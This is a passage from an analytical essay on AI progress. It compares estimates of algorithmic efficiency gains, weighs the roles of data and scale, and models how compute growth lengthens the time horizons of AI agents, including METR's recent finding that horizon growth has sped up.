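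*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a still higher estimate. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute that any developer had used to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Much of that drop could come from distillation, which helps a developer match the capability of an existing model with less compute. Distillation is less help in building the most capable model, because there is no better model to copy.

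Other estimates agree more closely, but that is weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three that all imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. Two of them cover the compute needed to train a model, while the third covers the compute needed to run one, which can fall for different reasons.

### Which inventions produced the gains?

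Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions that could explain a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. In each ablation, they replaced one component of a small modern language model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

No single component made more than a twofold difference. Changing where the network rescales the numbers passing through it had the largest effect, a 1.87-fold gain. Adam, now the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler procedure. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain.

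The components also improved efficiency less in combination than their individual gains suggest. Multiplying four of those gains predicts that a modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one built like the 2017 original, but the measured figure was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes by itself.

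They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. In small models, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. For improvements the team didn't test itself, published estimates are 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these gains together gives a total of about 76-fold, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

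### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by varying the amount of compute. Each tenfold increase reduced the loss above its floor by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage in compute efficiency roughly doubled each time. That advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of their experiments, and extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives about 77-fold.

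The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent algorithm, meaning its efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute. A scale-independent algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size. The smaller changes since 2017 look scale-independent as a group, because the modern Transformer and the 2017-style one improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

Another scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. The two rules give similar results at the modest scale of the 2020 experiments. As compute grows, the older rule makes models increasingly too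 large for their training data, so switching to the newer one helps more.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
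| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times larger than this total, and better data or many small inventions could explain the difference. The figure for rebalancing also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule and then switched away from it, which is unclear for many models.

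The exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results in the table come from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction gives a total as low as 485-fold or as high as almost 36,000-fold. Researchers also spent years learning to train large Transformers well and never did the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every variation tested.

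Their share may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the table counts mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold improvement. Two other studies found that the gain grows with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates disagree, but both are well above twofold.

### Measuring against an old method

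Because of scale dependence, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. A developer that built a larger mixture-of-experts model every year, without inventing anything new, would appear to improve its algorithmic efficiency by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Its efficiency wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues assume is half as efficient as a mixture-of-experts model at any scale. Using a method from 2012 as the baseline can therefore make growth in compute look like continual algorithmic invention.

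The distortion is smaller when the baseline is recent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is 3.3-fold. Suppose the company instead used the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain with compute held at the 2025 level is 2.5-fold. Davidson suspects that the labs compare models a year or less apart, in which case scale dependence would inflate their figures only modestly. The labs haven't published the data needed to check this.

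Another possibility, raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that developers found methods that favor large scale because they needed such methods. A researcher who expects ten times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well with it. So although scale-dependent methods have dominated in the past, researchers might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

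### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text in all their experiments, so they couldn't measure gains from better data. Patel and Han measured these gains directly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

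Patel and Han compared these models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been a poor measure because the models learned from different kinds of text. At 10^19 FLOP, the change from 2019 data to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the change in recipes to using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

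Changing both gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, which overstates the total, much as multiplying did in the ablations.

The 12-fold gain from data is four times the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier research. The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference. Good filtering selects clear, informative English text, which is well suited to multiple-choice questions. The Pile, a data set from early in the period that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than OpenWebText on these benchmarks but might have done better on tests of programming or medicine.

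It is unclear how far these results apply to leading models, since Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much training compute as the largest models in this experiment. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit unusually from clean data because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

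Small experiments also understate the value of better recipes. Many changes to model design prevent problems that appear only in large training runs, such as unstable training or chips running out of memory. These changes save little compute in a small model, but a developer might be unable to train a large one without them. Recipes could therefore matter more than data for leading models, even if the experiment's result holds for small ones.

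### Should better data count as an algorithm?

Forecasters often label any AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that this label is misleading because the progress comes largely from better data.

There is a case for counting better data as algorithmic progress. If cleaner text lets a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute, the developer saves as much as it would from a better network design with the same effect. Many improvements in data also come from better methods, such as training a small model to pick out useful pages.

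Data improvements have different limits from model design improvements. A good design costs almost nothing to reuse, while a company has to keep paying experts to write new examples. Filtering can only select from text that already exists. AI-written text can add to the supply, but producing it takes compute that estimates often leave out. For forecasting, it makes sense to count better data as algorithmic progress but estimate its future gains separately.

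Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers whether the fast measured rates are better explained by improved data or by scale-dependent algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 but has a broadly similar design. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which is hard to attribute to its design alone. Scale-dependent algorithms could explain part of this, since DeepSeek-V3 used far more compute. But they poorly explain why capabilities rose in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which improved data explains more easily.

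To me, this is the best reason to think that data matters for leading models too, because the direct experiments are so small. But the evidence is indirect, and improvements in reinforcement learning could have had the same effect. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning vary with compute as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

### How much of the growth came from algorithms?

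Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, also wrote the Epoch AI essay. His best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and Whitfill's criticism of his 2024 study potentially devastating. A recalculation of that study with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, far wider than the original.

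Ho still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, partly because different methods all give results consistent with it. He notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. That implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. An estimate based on time horizons is similar, at about 3.5-fold.

The last column below shows the share of growth in effective compute that would come from algorithms and data if training compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for the largest language models since 2020.

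| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Share from algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6-fold | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, extended from small models | 2.1-fold | 32% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss of published models | 2.7-fold | 38% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 53% |
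| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 59% |
| MIRI | Cheapest way to match an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold | 63–72% |

The shares vary less than the yearly gains because they depend on the logarithms of those gains. Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year corresponds to a share of 30% to 71%. For leading models, I would give more weight to the middle rows than to the top or bottom ones, because the small experiments miss gains that appear only at large scale and the catch-up rate includes savings from copying better models.

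Any division of gains between compute and algorithms is partly arbitrary, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and at least 352-fold at 2023 levels. The increase came from using the same invention with more compute, but a calculation like the one in the table credits all of it to algorithms.

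## How does more compute or a better algorithm let a model finish longer tasks?

A long task is a chain of steps, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gets further along it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

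n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success on each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that number. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds half a point to a benchmark score but doubles the length of task the model can finish. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a point, to 99.75%.

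Each tenfold increase in effective compute shrinks the gap between pretraining loss and its floor by a roughly constant percentage. Suppose the error rate per step behaved the same way and halved with each tenfold increase. For a model that starts with a 1% error rate, the length of task it could finish half the time would grow from 69 steps to 138 and then to 277. An algorithm that needed 90% less compute for the same result would have the same effect as ten times the compute. Steady exponential growth in compute or algorithmic efficiency would then produce exponential growth in task length, even while benchmark scores seemed to flatten out.

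### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models can keep going for longer on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from two open families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), and answered without writing out any reasoning.

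All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the gains didn't seem to shrink as size increased, though three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

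A model that stayed at 99% accuracy would have lasted 69 turns, so errors must have become more frequent as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues separated two causes by rewriting earlier turns of the conversation. When they made all the previous answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but this loss shrank with model size and nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and this additional loss did not shrink with model size. They think this happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes the likely continuation is another one.

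Training models through reinforcement learning to reason before answering solved the second problem. Versions of Qwen3 trained this way were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also helped when models had to add up many words in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle more than six words without reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176 by reasoning first, which took more inference compute.

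In this experiment, larger models handled long conversations better, but only the change in method stopped errors from leading to more errors. Scale and better methods were therefore not interchangeable here, although effective compute combines them into one measure as if they were.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive element:

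success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which is also its half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by repeating itself. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

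The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when users need more reliability. The 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, or about 50 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and found that they gave similar rankings and broadly similar horizons.

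The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, didn't fit people's results in METR's data. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under the model, they would have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate either. They do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. A more flexible formula raises t / h to a power κ. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites estimates of κ from 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.7, an agent would complete 32% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under the half-life model,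 and 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon, compared with 71%.

A falling failure rate could mean that agents repair their mistakes, or that the riskiest part of a task is understanding what it asks for. It could also be an artifact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on one kind of task and 15 minutes on another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. The agent completes 45% of the one-hour tasks and 36% of the two-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 20% for the two-hour tasks. Nearly all of the successes at either length come from the easier kind, so the average success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, even though the failure rate on each kind never changes.

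Zhao proved that METR's curve can't rule out this explanation. Even a failure rate that rises during every task could produce the same curve, given the right mixture of difficulties. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they hold its difficulty fixed. An anonymous study that Zhao describes used them to correct for differences between tasks and found that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. That correction assumes longer tasks aren't harder per minute, which METR's data can't confirm.

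Zhao's experiments cast doubt on whether a step has a fixed difficulty. In four experiments, asking two open reasoning models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were unchanged. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of material in the prompt. A two-day task may therefore be harder than two one-day tasks, even apart from the extra chances to fail.

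### Stamina or knowledge?

The step model assumes that no mistake can be repaired. Programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish their projects, because a failed test or an error message shows them what to fix. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the task length it completes half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138. If it repairs nine errors in ten, that length rises to 693 steps, even though the agent is no more accurate at individual steps. An algorithm that teaches a model to check its work could therefore lengthen the tasks it can finish as much as a large increase in scale. But when Sinha and colleagues told models without reasoning training to verify their answers, the instruction only partly stopped old mistakes from causing new ones.

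The step model also leaves out knowledge. Longer tasks tend to need a wider range of skills, and an agent that lacks one of them will fail however carefully it works. Repeated attempts can help separate carelessness from ignorance, because a careless agent would succeed on some attempts, while one that lacked a necessary skill would fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% actually were.

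On this view, a model's time horizon depends mostly on how much relevant training data it has learned from. The time a human needs for a task is a rough measure of how many separate things the task requires, and p is the share of those things that the model's training has prepared it for. A model prepared for 98% of them would complete about half of the tasks that have 34 requirements. If the share a model is unprepared for shrinks by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in relevant data, and developers increase that data exponentially, time horizons also grow exponentially.

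Compute would still matter, because learning from more examples and generating practice tasks for reinforcement learning both take more of it. But general-purpose compute would help less than compute spent on the right material, and better data would be the most valuable kind of algorithmic progress. Horizons could keep growing in software, where a program can grade millions of attempts, while lagging in fields with few examples or slow feedback.

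Missing knowledge can't explain every failure, because the models in the running-total experiment failed even with everything they needed in the prompt. But on METR's tasks, the large share of unanimous results suggests that gaps in ability matter more than random slips. Past growth would look similar under either explanation, but a developer short of compute should work on careful checking if slips are the main problem and on wider training data if gaps in ability are.

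### Llama and Qwen at several sizes

Whichever explanation is right, researchers can measure the size of compute's effect by comparing models that share the same methods but differ in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1, with sizes from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and also estimated horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

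They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute, using the same slope for every line but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906). The fit would have been worse if compute had helped one family much more than the other, or if the relationship had been strongly curved.

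The points did level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of different sizes on the same text, so the balance between model size and data changed with scale. Leading developers have probably kept that balance steadier. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the changing balance by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount a well-balanced design would have needed to reach the same pretraining loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

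The slope is the horizon elasticity, estimated at about 0.454, so a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Doubling effective compute lengthens it by 37%, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

Some of the levelling off remained after the correction. A curve whose slope falls as compute grows had an R² of 0.972, against 0.949 for the straight lines. The curve has an extra parameter, so it was bound to fit at least as well, and two families are too few to tell which shape is right. But the difference is important for forecasting, because with a falling slope each further tenfold increase in compute produces a smaller gain in task length.

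The experiment also provides little evidence about today's largest models. The biggest Llama 3.1 model used about a twelfth as much training compute as Grok 4, and both model families tested predate most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. Because both families are modern Transformers, the experiment also can't show whether a very different algorithm would have a different slope. Extra compute improves pretraining loss more for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the elasticity of time horizons may also depend on the algorithm.

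### Dividing the growth between compute and algorithms

With an elasticity from models that share the same methods, it becomes possible to divide up the growth in time horizons. If the horizon depends only on effective compute, and the elasticity is constant, then

horizon = constant × (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^elasticity

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and following each term over time gives

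horizon growth = elasticity × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

All three growth rates are logarithmic. The seven-month doubling is a rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 shows that effective compute must have grown at a rate of about 2.6, or nearly 14-fold a year. The calculation by Whitfill and colleagues implies that training compute grew at about 1.35, or 3.9-fold a year, for the models in METR's data whose compute is known. The remainder, 1.265, is algorithmic progress:

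1.19 ≈ 0.454 × (1.35 + 1.265)

Growth in compute accounted for 52% of the increase in time horizons, and algorithmic progress accounted for the other 48%. Together they doubled the horizon every seven months, whereas either alone would have taken about 14.

The algorithmic rate corresponds to a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency a year. Unlike estimates based on pretraining loss, it includes improvements in post-training. But because it is calculated as a residual and not measured directly, it also includes anything else that lengthened horizons, such as better tools for agents or more inference compute, and any error in the other three numbers.

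The 95% confidence interval for the algorithmic rate is 0.667 to 3.614, or a gain of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. With compute growth held at 1.35, the algorithms' share would be between 33% and 73%. The central estimate is an equal split, but the data are also consistent with either driver contributing twice as much as the other.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the elasticity. The table below keeps the growth of horizons and compute fixed and changes only that number.

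| Horizon elasticity | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithms' share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.8-fold | 60% |
| 0.454 | 3.5-fold | 48% |
| 0.6 | 1.9-fold | 32% |

A weaker effect of compute makes algorithms look more important, as in the estimates based on loss and benchmarks. If we use the fivefold yearly compute growth of the largest training runs instead of 3.9-fold, the algorithmic gain falls to about 2.8-fold a year and its share to 39%.

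The equation can divide past growth between compute and algorithms, but it doesn't show how much of the algorithmic part would have happened with fewer chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues make an assumption about this to produce their forecasts.

### Is an hour always worth the same?

A constant elasticity means that a given percentage increase in effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. That should hold only if multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. The curve also predicted results better than the straight line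 on groups of tasks held out of the fit.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a flat stretch raises the elasticity. Suppose that multiplying effective compute by 4.6 always adds one unit of ability. Outside the flat stretch, each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, so the extra compute doubles the horizon and the elasticity is 0.454. Inside the flat stretch, each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit, so the same one-unit gain in ability doubles the horizon four times, from 2 minutes to 32, and the elasticity is 1.8.

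An elasticity estimated from models in the flat stretch would be too high for models with horizons of several hours. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate may have this problem, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, when many models had horizons of minutes. Correcting it would lower the estimated elasticity and raise the estimate of algorithmic progress.

The distortion is probably smaller than the example suggests. METR fits a straight line across all of its tasks, so its published horizons don't jump when a model enters the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly and rescaled the results to minutes. The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996), more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own bent line did. METR's figures therefore work well as a general score of ability on software tasks, even where they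 misstate the length of task a model can finish. The constant elasticity is easier to defend as a claim about that score than about hours of work.

Errors in the human times matter less to the elasticity if they affect every model equally. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would change the constant in the equation but not the elasticity. No variant of that reanalysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even a 10% change would put algorithmic progress between about 2.8- and 4.7-fold a year, a much narrower range than the uncertainty in the elasticity produces.

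The absolute lengths of time horizons on other benchmarks have the same weakness. *weirdml time horizons* applied the method to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, using language models to estimate how long people would take. Calibrating those estimates against the author's own predictions for three tasks made the horizons three to eight times shorter. The doubling time was 5.7 months, close to METR's long-run figure.

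Errors that affect recent models more than old ones are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had lengthened the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, which cut some recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about 0.04 a year for a trend measured over six years, but by 0.11 a year for one measured over two. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

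Time horizons at success rates above 50% are even harder to estimate. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. Moss's estimate of the variation included tasks for which METR had only guessed how long humans would take, which may explain much of the disagreement.

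Moss's result about the shape of the trend is more important for the elasticity. Steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and growth that eventually levels off all fitted METR's recent data about equally well, but their forecasts diverge quickly beyond that data. The average predicted date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves.

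Whitfill and colleagues partly justify a constant elasticity by noting that compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates. If horizon growth is accelerating while effective compute grows steadily, the elasticity must be rising. If the elasticity is falling, as it may be given the levelling off in Llama and Qwen, effective compute must have grown faster and faster to keep horizons on trend. Growth in developers' training compute hasn't sped up, so the extra growth would have to come from algorithms.

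## Why has the time horizon grown faster since 2024?

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend for at least two years. When METR re-estimated them in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the seven-month trend.

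The new tasks account for some of the difference. On METR's previous task set, the two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old tasks and 3.5 minutes on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 minutes on the new ones. The gap between the same two models therefore widened from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, and the average doubling time over those 32 months fell from 172 days to 151.

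| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

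The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. The old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, half the central forecast, though the confidence interval was so wide that Cotra didn't take the estimate literally.

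For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found a doubling time of 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is at the top of the range Cotra thought likely.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January. The difference is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR had changed its tasks again, and the previous change alone had moved the estimate by 20 days.

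### Eight curves and four measures

Few models set a new record on METR's tasks in any one year, so it helps to check other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means steady progress, and another could have a single bend. A third was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five curved upward by different amounts, and the steepest reached infinity on a finite date.

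A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. For the time horizon, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the next six months of results. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held for four ways of choosing which models to include, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

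Several upward curves predicted individual measures about as well as two straight lines did, so the study can't establish an exact growth rate. The choice between them greatly affects forecasts, because the straight lines imply that horizons will keep growing exponentially at the new, faster rate, while the curves imply that the rate will keep rising.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting it best. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

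The date of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, too late to have caused a change in April. But with so few models, the estimated date could easily be off by several months. A 40% speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, so METR's newer tasks and the models released since then must account for the rest of the drop to 3.6 months.

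### Is the speed-up an artifact of the tasks?

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, which raises a doubt about the growth measured in 2024 in particular. The horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to two hours for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 2.4 months on average. For much of that time, the best models had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability could still have produced an unusually large gain in measured horizon, even though METR's straight-line fit probably smooths out some of the effect.

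That explanation is incomplete, because growth did not return to its old pace once models passed 30 minutes. The horizon rose from two hours for o3 to a 40-hour working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is 4.3 doublings. METR published its update 19 months after o3's release, so the average doubling took at most 4.4 months. On the old trend, a model released 19 months after o3 would have a horizon of about 13 hours, not 40. The two horizons were measured on different task sets, but the change of tasks would have to triple the measured horizon to explain the gap.

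It is less clear how far the speed-up extends beyond tests of this kind. Epoch's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and developers work hard to improve at both. Agreement among the measures therefore confirms the speed-up less strongly than it would if they covered unrelated skills.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use in their own work. Naam converted Epoch Capabilities Index scores into 80% time horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the conversion. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but from June to October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend. Four months is a short period, but the slower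 growth is a reason not to assume that all of an AI company's work has sped up as much as METR's tasks suggest.

### Pretraining improved too late to explain 2024

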